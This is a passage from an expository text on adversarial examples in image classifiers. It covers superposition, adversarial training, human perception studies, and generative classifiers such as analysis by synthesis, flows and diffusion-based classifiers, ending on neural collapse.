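Another account attributes adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in feature space and letting the directions overlap. This works because few features are present in any one picture. But the overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ, an absent feature j appears to have strength aᵢ times the overlap between their directions.

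Suppose a feature for "antlers" has an overlap of 0.2 with each of 400 other features. In an ordinary picture, three of those features are present with strength 1, which adds 0.6 to the antler signal, and the network can learn to ignore signals that small. An attacker raises all 400 by 0.05. If each feature can be changed separately in the input, this change has length 0.05 × √400 = 1. It raises the antler signal by 400 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 4, whereas a change of the same length aimed directly at antlers would raise it by 1. This is Goodfellow's argument that small effects add up over many pixels, applied to features.

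*Toy Models of Superposition* introduced the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small artificial networks, but made only tentative claims about how much it explained in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, training small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then recover them. As the features became rarer in the data, the networks packed more of them into the same neurons and generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features shared neurons in opposite pairs. Adversarial training led the networks to pack in fewer features. On average, features interfered with one another about twice as much in the ordinary networks as in the adversarially trained ones.

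Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition in ResNet-18, a real image classifier, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in such a network. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of active features. It rebuilt the robust networks' values more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect because values that varied in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild. Adversarial examples from a strong, repeated attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but those from the one-step fast gradient method raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis allow that other causes may contribute.

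If the superposition account is right, a network could have a good feature for antlers that still activates when there are none, because of how the network stores it. Adversarial examples would then be poor evidence that the network lacks the concept of a deer. The account can also accommodate the experiment with wrong labels, since on this view an attack activates combinations of features that are useful in themselves. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a link between the two theories. It suggests that adversarial training removes non-robust features because each one an attack flips adds to the loss, and that removing them leaves more room for the other features.

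### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes the loss small even after the worst allowed change to each picture:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where no pixel changes by more than ε

The inner maximum has no formula, so an algorithm approximates it by repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

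x ← proj(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)))

Here α is the step size, and proj takes any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value and brings it back within that limit. The outer part of the training then adjusts the weights using the altered picture and its correct label. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 uses ten such steps with ε = 8/255. Each round of training then takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

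For normally distributed classes, Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes a classifier treat the data as if they varied more than they do in the directions where they vary least. Suppose the two-cat classifier treats body shape as having a variance of 1, like spottedness. The log-odds become 4x₁ + 0.02x₂ − 8, so the typical leopard's margin returns to 2 and the error rate to 2.3 percent. Accuracy falls by one percentage point here because the classifier now makes almost no use of a feature that did help. Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

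In practice, adversarial training makes networks much less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The table shows the results for three datasets. The last column gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Cost in ordinary accuracy |
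|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison correctly labels 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures and 75.28 percent of attacked ones. An ordinary network that Li and colleagues tested mislabelled nearly every attacked picture, even though the changes were half as large.

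These figures should be judged against a ceiling below 100 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures each to predict how robustness grows with scale. Their best network reached about 74 percent accuracy under attack, and their formula levels off near 90 percent however large the network and dataset become. They also showed people pictures that had fooled the network, and estimated that human accuracy under the same attack would be about 90 percent too. Roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer showed what their labels said, so the network's answers on those pictures may be better than the labels. The human study was small, and its pictures were designed to fool a network rather than a person, which favours people in the comparison.

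Adversarial training also changes which parts of a picture influence the answer. Researchers often display the gradient of a class's score as an image, which usually looks like static for ordinary networks. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues observed that for robust networks it tends to show recognisable parts of the object, a finding that Ilyas and colleagues set out to explain. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes a similar contrast in medical scans, where a robust network's maps followed the anatomy more closely.

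The two-cat classifier shows why. Before adversarial training, the gradient of its log-odds is (4, 200), which points almost entirely along a difference in body shape that people can't see. After training, the gradient is (4, 0.02), which is exactly the direction from the average lion to the average leopard. A person would see spots in this second gradient, but it still contains only what separates the two species. So a gradient that makes sense to people shows that a network uses visible features, but the network may still not represent what lions and leopards have in common.

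### What people see in adversarial images

Adversarial patterns can influence people too, which makes it harder to argue that the patterns have nothing to do with the categories. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures in ways that fooled ten networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. Participants had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The changes made them choose wrongly more often. When neither label was right, as when they had to label a spider as cabbage or broccoli, they tended to choose the one the attack had aimed for. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the changes fooled people only when time was short, which suggests that a longer look corrects the first impression.

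Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone tested in 2019 whether people can guess how a network will label an image. Their eight experiments used five sets of adversarial images, including the evolved patterns of Nguyen's group. In the first experiment, participants saw a pattern with the network's label and one random alternative, and chose the network's label about three times in four. This task is easier than recognising an object, because a person who sees only stripes can still work out that "school bus" fits better than "starfish". Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2020 that people's agreement with the networks varied greatly from image to image, and fell close to chance when the three researchers chose different images or offered more suitable alternative labels.

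In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They made two altered versions of a photograph, each aimed at a different class, and asked people, for example, which version of a vase photograph looked more like a cat. People picked the version aimed at "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. The preference was small, and nobody in this experiment mistook a vase for a cat.

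All three studies forced people to choose, just as a softmax with no "none of these" option forces a network to choose. They show that human vision responds weakly to some patterns that networks respond to strongly, but not that people would accept the altered picture as a member of the class. Robust networks come closer to producing changes that people would accept this way. Bartoldson and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Guy Gaziv and others, report that pictures altered to fool an adversarially trained network also fool people more easily, and that extra time may not help.

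### Predictive artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts the evidence that non-robust features predict labels on natural data. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he asks whether these features are real properties of the pictured objects or *artefacts* produced by the way a system processes its input. His best-known example is lens flare. The bright spots in a photograph come from light interacting with the camera's lens, and nothing in the scene has their shape. The camera is working normally, though, and someone who understands lens flare can use the spots to work out where the sun was. An artefact can therefore be informative without being a bug or a property of the object.

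The riddle in the title goes back to Nelson Goodman, who asked why we expect some regularities to continue and not others. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each is also "grue", an invented word for things that are either examined before some future date and green, or not examined before then and blue. We can't tell from past observations which description to rely on. Similarly, we can't tell from high accuracy on photographs from the same source whether the pattern a network uses belongs to deer or only to the way this kind of network processes this kind of photograph. Scientists learn over time to recognise artefacts in their instruments, and Buckner argues that deep learning researchers need a theory that would let them do the same.

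The evidence so far is mixed. Networks of different designs find the same fragile patterns, which suggests that the patterns are in the photographs. But different networks could also share an artefact, just as many makes of camera produce lens flare, and the patterns largely lose their value when networks learn in another way, as one would expect of artefacts. The patterns are invisible to people, but that doesn't settle whether they are real features, because biologists identify leopards by shared DNA that nobody can see.

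Whichever account is right, an ordinary network fails the test of using the features that make something a member of a category. In the experiment with wrong labels, everyone agreed that the altered cats were still cats, including the researchers who argued that the added patterns were real features of deer. The accounts differ on what else the network may have learned. In Nakkiran's problem with black and white pictures, the network first learned the right boundary, then distorted it by fitting wrong labels. If superposition is the explanation, the right features could be present but badly stored. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network may also have learned what deer look like, but training for accuracy alone does not make it rely on that more than on a pattern nobody can see.

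## Classifiers that model each class, 2018 to 2026

If networks fail because training rewards them only for separating classes, a classifier that models each class should fail less. Nguyen and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2014, but no generative model could then handle large enough images. By 2018 researchers could test it on small images. A generative classifier still has a decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two highest values of p(x|y)p(y) tie, but its models of the classes on either side determine where that boundary lies.

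### Labelling a digit by redrawing it

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained a separate generative model for each of the ten digits. Each model was a *variational autoencoder*, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder draws an image from a code. Because the decoder for 3s was trained only on 3s, it draws images of 3s.

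To label a new image x, their method, called analysis by synthesis, looks for the code from which each decoder draws the closest match. If Gᵢ(z) is the drawing that the decoder for class i makes from code z, the score of that class, leaving out a constant, is

ℓᵢ(x) = max over z of [ −‖Gᵢ(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ½‖z‖² ]

The first term penalizes differences between the drawing and the image, and the second penalizes unusual codes. For each class, the algorithm tries 8,000 random codes and then improves the best one in 50 small steps. It does not use the encoder at this stage, because an attacker could fool the encoder, just as they could fool any other network.

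These scores can't change as sharply as an ordinary network's. Suppose the best drawing of a 3 is 2 units from the image and the best drawing of an 8 is 6 units away. Ignoring the penalty on codes, a change of length 1.9 can increase the first distance to at most 3.9 and reduce the second to at least 4.1, so the image is still closer to a 3. With a full version of this argument, Schott and his colleagues guarantee an average margin of at least 0.69 if the search finds the best codes.

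They also changed the softmax, so that an input unlike every class, such as the spotted sofa, no longer gets a confident label. Analysis by synthesis adds a small constant η to every class:

p(y|x) = (exp(αℓᵧ) + η) / Σₖ (exp(αℓₖ) + η)

Here α is a scaling factor. With η set to 0.01 and each cat's density measured relative to its peak, a typical leopard gets a leopard probability of 1.01/1.0203, or 0.99. The sofa gets 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, which favours neither cat. When Schott's group tried the same rule on ordinary networks, it did not help with unrecognisable images. The rule works only if the scores decrease for inputs far from the data.

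The table gives accuracy on MNIST digits under the strongest combination of attacks the group could assemble, for three limits on the attacker.

| Classifier | No attack | Total length up to 1.5 | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 12 pixels, by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Convolutional network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
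| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network was trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and did best against those, but an attacker who could change any 12 pixels always fooled it. Analysis by synthesis did far better against that attack and against changes of limited length. Its accuracy was only 8 percent when every pixel could change by 0.3, which is a total length of 8.4 over 784 pixels. Rounding the pixels raised this to 77 percent, but rounding alone raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 0 to 64 percent, so much of the gain need not come from modelling the digits. The nearest-neighbour rule, which just compares an image with stored examples, also beat the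 adversarially trained network in the second column.

Analysis by synthesis also made different kinds of errors. Starting from noise, the researchers could produce unrecognisable images that the ordinary and adversarially trained networks labelled with at least 90 percent confidence, but they could not do the same with analysis by synthesis. The altered digits that fooled it often looked partway between two digits, and a person might also misread them.

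Schott and colleagues warn that the method may look more robust than it is, because attackers can't easily compute gradients through the search for codes. The method also performed poorly on photographs, labelling only 54 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly in a preliminary test.

### The deep Bayes classifier

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced the long search with a quick estimate. Their *deep Bayes* classifier uses one model for all the classes, with the label as part of the model. For each possible label y, an encoder proposes K = 10 codes, and the score is

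log p(x, y) ≈ log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ|x, y) ]

where q is the probability with which the encoder proposes a code. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the encoder proposes some codes more often than others. The label with the highest score wins.

They built four generative versions and three discriminative ones from similar parts, which makes it easier to tell the effect of modelling the classes from the effect of the architecture. The generative versions were generally more robust. But a discriminative version that passed its input through a narrow code also resisted some attacks well, so the architecture contributed to robustness too.

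Under a repeated gradient attack that could change each pixel of a digit by up to 0.3, the four generative versions kept between 2 and 30 percent accuracy, well below the 88 percent of the adversarially trained network in Schott's tests. For photographs, the group used only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, because two of the generative versions got less than half of the full ten-class test set right. On this easier task, the generative versions kept 67 to 84 percent accuracy when pixels could change by 0.05. Without an attack, their accuracy was about 89 to 92 percent, compared with 95 to 97 percent for the discriminative classifiers.

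The group also tested whether low probabilities could reveal an attack. Their detector rejected an image if log p(x, y) was unusually low for the label the classifier had chosen. They set the threshold to reject 5 percent of ordinary training images, then designed an attack on both the classifier and the detector. The results below are for the most robust version on digits, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel.

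| Emphasis on evading the detector | Accuracy | Share of errors detected | Undetected errors, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| Low | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| Medium | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| High | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

The last column, which follows from the other two, shows that the attack defeated the classifier and the detector at the same time on more than a fifth of the images, although Li, Bradshaw and Sharma conclude that it can't. On aeroplanes and frogs, a similar attack reduced the accuracy of two versions to about 60 and 30 percent, and the detector caught very few of the errors. The researchers suspect that the attack had found a place near real images where the model's density is wrongly high.

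Adversarial examples transferred fairly well between generative versions, but less well between generative and discriminative ones. The researchers infer that the two kinds of classifier have very different decision boundaries. So modelling the classes moves the boundary, although an attacker can still find inputs that lie too close to it.

To handle all ten classes, the group fitted their models to features from a network trained on labels, instead of to pixels. Accuracy stayed at around 90 percent, and the classifier was much more robust than the original network. A discriminative version fitted to the same features also improved clearly, and it did about as well as the generative versions that used features from a late layer. The generative versions did better only with features from an earlier layer. Part of the gain therefore came from something other than modelling the classes, and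 the features came from the kind of training that the critics blame.

### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods

The proposed remedy depends on p(x) being low for images unlike the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that p(x) can be higher for such images than for images like the training data. They mainly used a *flow*, a type of generative model that computes p(x) exactly, and reported the result in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A flow trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, scored 3.46 bits on new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 on photographs of house numbers. An image has 3,072 values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, and the model's density was typically about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for a house number than for a new CIFAR-10 image.

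Flows trained on clothing also gave higher likelihoods to digits than to clothing, and flows trained on faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. Two other types of generative model had the same fault, and averaging five flows did not remove it. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model describes images as normally distributed, with the same variance s² for each of n pixel values. If other images have the same average but a variance of v, their average log-density exceeds that of the training images by

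n(s² − v) / (2s²)

This is positive whenever v is smaller than s². With 3,072 pixel values and a variance 10 percent smaller, it is about 154, so the density is e¹⁵⁴ times higher. The average image, a nearly uniform grey, has the highest density of all, but the model would almost never generate it, because in so many dimensions almost all generated images lie far from the centre.

Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation of this kind for a simplified flow. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have similar averages, but the variance of house numbers is 11 to 21 percent lower, depending on the colour channel. Making the images in either set greyer raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour scored highest. The researchers concluded that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than what the images mean.

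The spotted sofa was easy to reject because it differed from cats in a direction where cats hardly vary. Images of house numbers don't show animals, but their pixel values are closer to the centre of the data than those of most animal images. A rule that rejects images with low p(x) would therefore reject many cats and dogs before it rejected a house number. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma suggest also rejecting images with unusually high likelihoods. This would catch many of the house numbers, but not unfamiliar images with normal likelihoods.

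### How little a label adds to the likelihood

These experiments used models of all the images together, so a separate model of each class might have done better. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) tested flows that take the class into account. One trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way classified only 56.8 percent of test images correctly.

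Their explanation starts from the same fact as Hinton's case for learning to generate first, that images carry far more information than labels. Training a generative model on images and labels together minimises the average of

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

With ten classes, the second term is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for a model that gives every label the same probability. The first term, at about 3.5 bits per pixel value, is more than 10,000 bits. Learning to predict the label perfectly therefore reduces the total by about 0.03 percent, and a slightly better model of grass or sky could reduce it by as much. Most of what the network learns may have nothing to do with the class.

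Adding a term that rewarded correct classification raised accuracy to 83.2 percent but slightly lowered likelihood. So the flow became a fairly good classifier only when it was trained in part to separate classes, which is what ordinary classifiers are trained to do.

Even then, the model did not give a cat image labelled "dog" an unusually low likelihood. The right class gets a probability of 99.999 percent if its log-likelihood is about 14 higher than that of each other class. But log-likelihoods run into the thousands and vary from image to image by much more than 14. A model can therefore give "cat" a probability of almost 1 for an image whose likelihood as a dog is well within the ordinary range for dogs.

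Fetaya's group also blended pairs of images to examine the space between classes. On digits, the blends were far less likely than real images, so a region of low density separated the classes, but on CIFAR-10 the blends were more likely. Nalisnick's explanation would account for the CIFAR-10 result, because blending two photographs usually lowers the contrast. The high likelihood of these blends also made possible an attack that moves through the space between two images. After the researchers adapted this attack to evade detection, it fooled both the classifier and the detector on every CIFAR-10 image tested and on none of the digits. The success of analysis by synthesis on digits was therefore a poor guide to results on photographs.

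Better models would not guarantee safety either. Fetaya and colleagues proved this with an example in which class A fills a ball and almost all its members lie in a thin outer shell, as they would in any evenly filled ball with many dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, if the shell's thickness is 1 percent of the inner radius, the region inside the shell holds only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ball's volume. Suppose that one in a million members of class A, and one in a billion members of class B, fall in this inner region. An input there is 1,000 times more likely to be an A than a B. But a model that spreads class A evenly over the whole ball assigns A so little probability there that it rates B about 19,000 times more likely.

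This mistake hardly affects how well the model fits the data, because so few inputs fall in the inner part. But an attacker can move any A from the shell into the inner part with a change of 0.01. The model then gives the input a likelihood about 19,000 times higher, so no test for low likelihood would detect the attack. This artificial example rules out a general guarantee that a good generative model will resist attack, but it doesn't show that models of photographs fail for this reason.

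### Labelling an image by removing noise

Accuracy on photographs improved with diffusion models, which can generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Many of them take a label or a caption as an extra input. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such models into classifiers without any further training. Their method has five steps:

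1. Choose a noise level t and a set of random numbers n, and mix them with the image: xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · n, where aₜ is smaller at higher noise levels.
2. Give the network the noisy image with one of the possible labels, c, and let it predict the noise.
3. Measure the squared difference between the prediction and the real noise, and do the same for every other label.
4. Repeat this with other noise levels and other random numbers, and average the errors for each label.
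5. Choose the label with the smallest average error.

If n̂(xₜ, c) is the noise the network predicts for label c, the average error and the resulting probability are

E(c) = average over t and n of ‖n − n̂(xₜ, c)‖²

p(c|x) = exp(−E(c)) / Σₖ exp(−E(k))

The method works because a correct label makes it easier to tell the picture from the noise. In theory, the negative error, −E(c), stands in for log p(x|c), up to a constant. A diffusion model can't compute log p(x|c) exactly, but its training maximises a lower bound on it, and −E(c) is a simplified form of that bound.

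The errors vary widely with the random numbers, so estimating each one accurately would take too many trials. The difference between two labels' errors varies much less. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the difference between the errors for the correct label and "Samoyed" was far more consistent than either error. The method therefore uses the same noise for every label and needs only a few hundred trials. But these trials estimate only how the labels compare, and recognising that the sofa is neither cat would take an accurate estimate of how well each label fits by itself.

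The method is still slow. For a set of pet breeds, the researchers tried each label 25 times, kept the best five and tried those another 225 times, which took 18 seconds per image on one graphics card. With ImageNet's thousand classes, one image took about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, one card would need about 19 months to classify the 50,000 images in the standard ImageNet test.

A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet and its labels classified ImageNet images with 79.1 percent accuracy. On some unusual images, it was more accurate than discriminative classifiers that were trained on the same data and had similar accuracy on ordinary images. Extra data can't explain this advantage, but the architecture or the much larger amount of computation per image might. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on captioned images, as a classifier. It was less accurate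 at naming objects than the best discriminative models trained on captions, but did better on a test of whether a caption's words are combined in the right way.

Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos tested large text-to-image models on pictures in which shape and texture conflict. The models mostly classified the pictures by shape, as people do, and their mistakes were more like people's than those of earlier networks. Huanran Chen and others found in 2023 and 2024 that diffusion classifiers can also resist adversarial attacks. Neither result shows that modelling the classes caused the behaviour. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, point out that the preference for shape may come from the text-to-image models' huge image training sets or from training on noisy images. They add that resistance to adversarial attacks has not generally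 carried over to new settings.

### Generative classifiers on shifted data

Li, Kumar and Pathak set out to separate these explanations by training every classifier from scratch on the same labelled data. They used five datasets in which a shortcut works for most training examples or the test data come from somewhere new:

- Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird.
- CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and very few of the men are blond.
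- Camelyon, which has microscope images of tissue from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing.
- FMoW, which has satellite images from different regions and years.
- CivilComments, where the task is to identify toxic comments, and references to particular groups of people can mislead a classifier.

For images, they trained a diffusion model with the default settings for generating pictures and classified with the noise-removal method. For text, they used a language model that predicts each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. They put the label at the start of the comment, so the model learns

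log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

To classify a comment, it computes this sum once with the label "toxic" and once with "not toxic", and chooses the label with the higher sum. The discriminative classifiers were residual networks with 50 to 152 layers for images and a transformer for text. Li and his co-authors trained them in the ordinary way and with three methods meant to counter shortcuts. They chose among training runs by accuracy on familiar data, because in practice nobody knows how the data will change.

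The table gives percent accuracy on new examples like the training data and on shifted data. Shifted accuracy is measured on the group of examples with the lowest accuracy, except for Camelyon, where it is measured on data from the new hospital.

| Dataset | Familiar, ordinary training | Familiar, generative | Shifted, ordinary training | Shifted, best discriminative method | Shifted, generative |
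|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on all five kinds of shifted data, though it led by only half a point on CelebA. On data like the training set, it lost to the best discriminative method on CelebA, which reached 94.1 percent, and it lost by nearly 11 points on CivilComments.

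The generative classifier's large lead on Waterbirds depends on training from scratch. Kirichenko's networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet, reached 74.9 percent on the worst group with ordinary training and 92.9 percent with a retrained last layer. The generative classifier's 79.4 percent is much better than discriminative training achieves with fewer than 5,000 pictures, but worse than the best result with more data and knowledge of the shortcut. This fits Ng and Jordan's finding that generative classifiers have an advantage when examples are scarce.

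### What causes the improvement

In the cleanest test of the objective, researchers trained the same type of language model, with the same number of weights, in three ways on CivilComments. In the first, the label came before the comment, so the model learned p(x|y). In the other two, the label came after the comment, and the model learned to predict either the label alone or the comment and then the label.

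| What the model learned to predict | Familiar data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the text made no difference unless the model also classified by how well each label predicted the text. This counts against the idea that generative training helps mainly by teaching a network better features. Architecture also matters, since the discriminative transformer in the main comparison, which reads the whole comment at once, reached 53.3 percent on the worst group, almost 18 points more than the discriminative language model here.

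Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that the objective matters because a discriminative classifier stops learning from most examples once it has found a shortcut. They confirmed this on CivilComments by measuring how strongly each comment would change the weights. The effect of typical comments quickly fell almost to zero for the discriminative model but rose slightly over training for the generative model, because there is always more to learn about how a comment continues.

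Extra training data may explain part of the gain on images. The diffusion models worked on compressed images, and the network that compressed them had trained on other pictures. When the researchers replaced that network with a simpler method fitted only to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4 to 61.7 percent, still nearly 29 points above the best discriminative result. On Camelyon, the same change raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8 to 93.8 percent.

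The image models also differed in size, with 395 million weights in the diffusion model and 26 million in the smallest residual network. Larger residual networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon. For text, the generative model was the smaller one. On Camelyon, a small generative classifier did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large.

The image experiments did not control for the computation used per image. With 100 noise samples for each of two labels, the diffusion model ran 200 times per image, while the residual networks ran once. For text, the generative model ran only twice per comment and still did better on the worst group, so extra computation is unlikely to fully explain the generative models' advantage. According to the study, diffusion models currently require too much computation to be practical classifiers.

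### When modelling the classes loses

Li, Kumar and Pathak also compared two simple classifiers on artificial data. Each example belongs to class y = 1 or y = −1. A reliable feature is normally distributed around y with a standard deviation of 0.15. A shortcut feature equals y for 90 percent of examples and −y for the rest, multiplied by a constant that the researchers could vary. Another 1,024 features are pure noise.

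The generative classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a normal distribution and uses Fisher's weights. Within a class, these features are independent, so each weight is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. With unlimited data, the weights are

reliable feature: 2 / 0.15² ≈ 88.9

shortcut: 1.6 / 0.36 ≈ 4.4

Linear discriminant analysis hardly uses the shortcut, because the shortcut varies so much within each class. If the shortcut were ten times as large, its weight would be a tenth as large and its effect on the score would be the same. The discriminative classifier was logistic regression, which gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin when a straight boundary can separate the training examples, as it can here. Any feature with large values can help to widen the margin. In the experiment, logistic regression relied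 substantially on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples, while linear discriminant analysis gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16.

The result changes if the reliable feature becomes less reliable. When the researchers raised its standard deviation to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. Part of the reason is that the reliable feature's weight in the formula drops to 2/0.36, or 5.6, not much more than the shortcut's 4.4. Even with unlimited data, the classifier would then mislabel about 37 percent of the examples where the shortcut is wrong. It gives the shortcut too much weight because it treats a feature that takes only two values as normally distributed, an example of the risk of wrong assumptions that Loog described. The correct log-odds give the shortcut a weight of 2.2, which would reduce that error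 rate to about 16 percent.

The results also depended on how noisy the other features were. With little noise, logistic regression did better on both familiar and shifted data. With a lot of noise, it overfitted, and the generative classifier did better on both. In between, each did better on one kind of data, as on CivilComments. So modelling the classes favours features that agree consistently with the label, whether or not those features make something a member of the class. For example, if every waterbird in the training set were on water, the water would match the label as consistently as the bird does.

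A generative classifier doesn't have to model a class well to classify accurately. On CelebA, the diffusion model was already about 90 percent accurate when the faces it generated still had obvious flaws. Li, Kumar and Pathak also show how to take any generative classifier and build another that gives every input the same label but generates completely different pictures:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) r(x)

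Here r(x) is any distribution that does not depend on the label, such as static, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the classes are equally common, adding r(x) raises every class's density by the same amount, so the decision boundary does not move. With λ close to 0, almost everything the new model generates for "leopard" is static, yet it labels photographs of leopards as accurately as the original.

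## What networks represent beneath the boundary, 2020 to 2026

A classifier's labels reveal little about what the network represents internally. The Waterbirds networks had learned good features for birds, but their decision boundary relied on the water in the background. Since 2020, researchers have looked more closely at what networks compute before the last layer, to find out whether a network can represent something like a concept and still separate classes with a linear boundary.

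### A line that compares averages

Engineers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the last layer's features during this phase. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven sets of images, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and found four tendencies, which they call *neural collapse*:

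1. The features of the training images in a class shrink towards the class average.
2. The class averages become equally far from their common centre and from one another.
3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network's label becomes the class whose average is nearest.

The fourth tendency follows from the others. Let μᵢ be the average of class i in feature space, μ the centre of all the averages, and mᵢ = μᵢ − μ. If the weights line up with the averages, wᵢ = αmᵢ for some positive number α. When training minimises squared error over C classes, the score of class i is then

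fᵢ = α mᵢ · (h − μ) + 1/C

The squared distance from an image's features h to the average of class i is

‖h − μᵢ‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2mᵢ · (h − μ) + ‖mᵢ‖²

The first and last terms on the right are the same for every class, the last because all the averages are equally far from the centre. Only the middle term differs between classes, so the class with the highest score also has the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues give a similar proof for the loss that most classifiers use. In their experiments, the two rules also came to agree on nearly all test images.

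Psychologists had distinguished between people who sort objects by a boundary and people who compare them with a prototype. In a fully collapsed network, both descriptions fit the same rule. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any flat boundary between two classes is halfway between many pairs of points. In the two-cat example, the line x₁ = 2 lies halfway between the average lion at (0, 0) and the average leopard at (4, 0), but also halfway between (−10, 50) and (14, 50), neither of which resembles a cat. The discovery was that the real class averages form such a pair in the features the network learned.

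The average also depends on what the features are. If a network recognises wolves by snow, its average wolf is mostly snow, and a husky photographed in snow will be close to it. Nor does a collapsed network reject things that are far from every average. If dᵢ and dⱼ are an image's distances from two class averages, subtracting one score from the other gives

fᵢ − fⱼ = (α/2)(dⱼ² − dᵢ²)

The gap between squared distances is therefore 67 times as large for an image at distances of 100 and 101 from the two class averages as for an image at distances of 1 and 2. The softmax labels the first image more confidently, even though it is far from both classes. A designer could reject images whose nearest average is too far away, but this works only if the features still encode what makes those images unusual.

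### What the averages leave out

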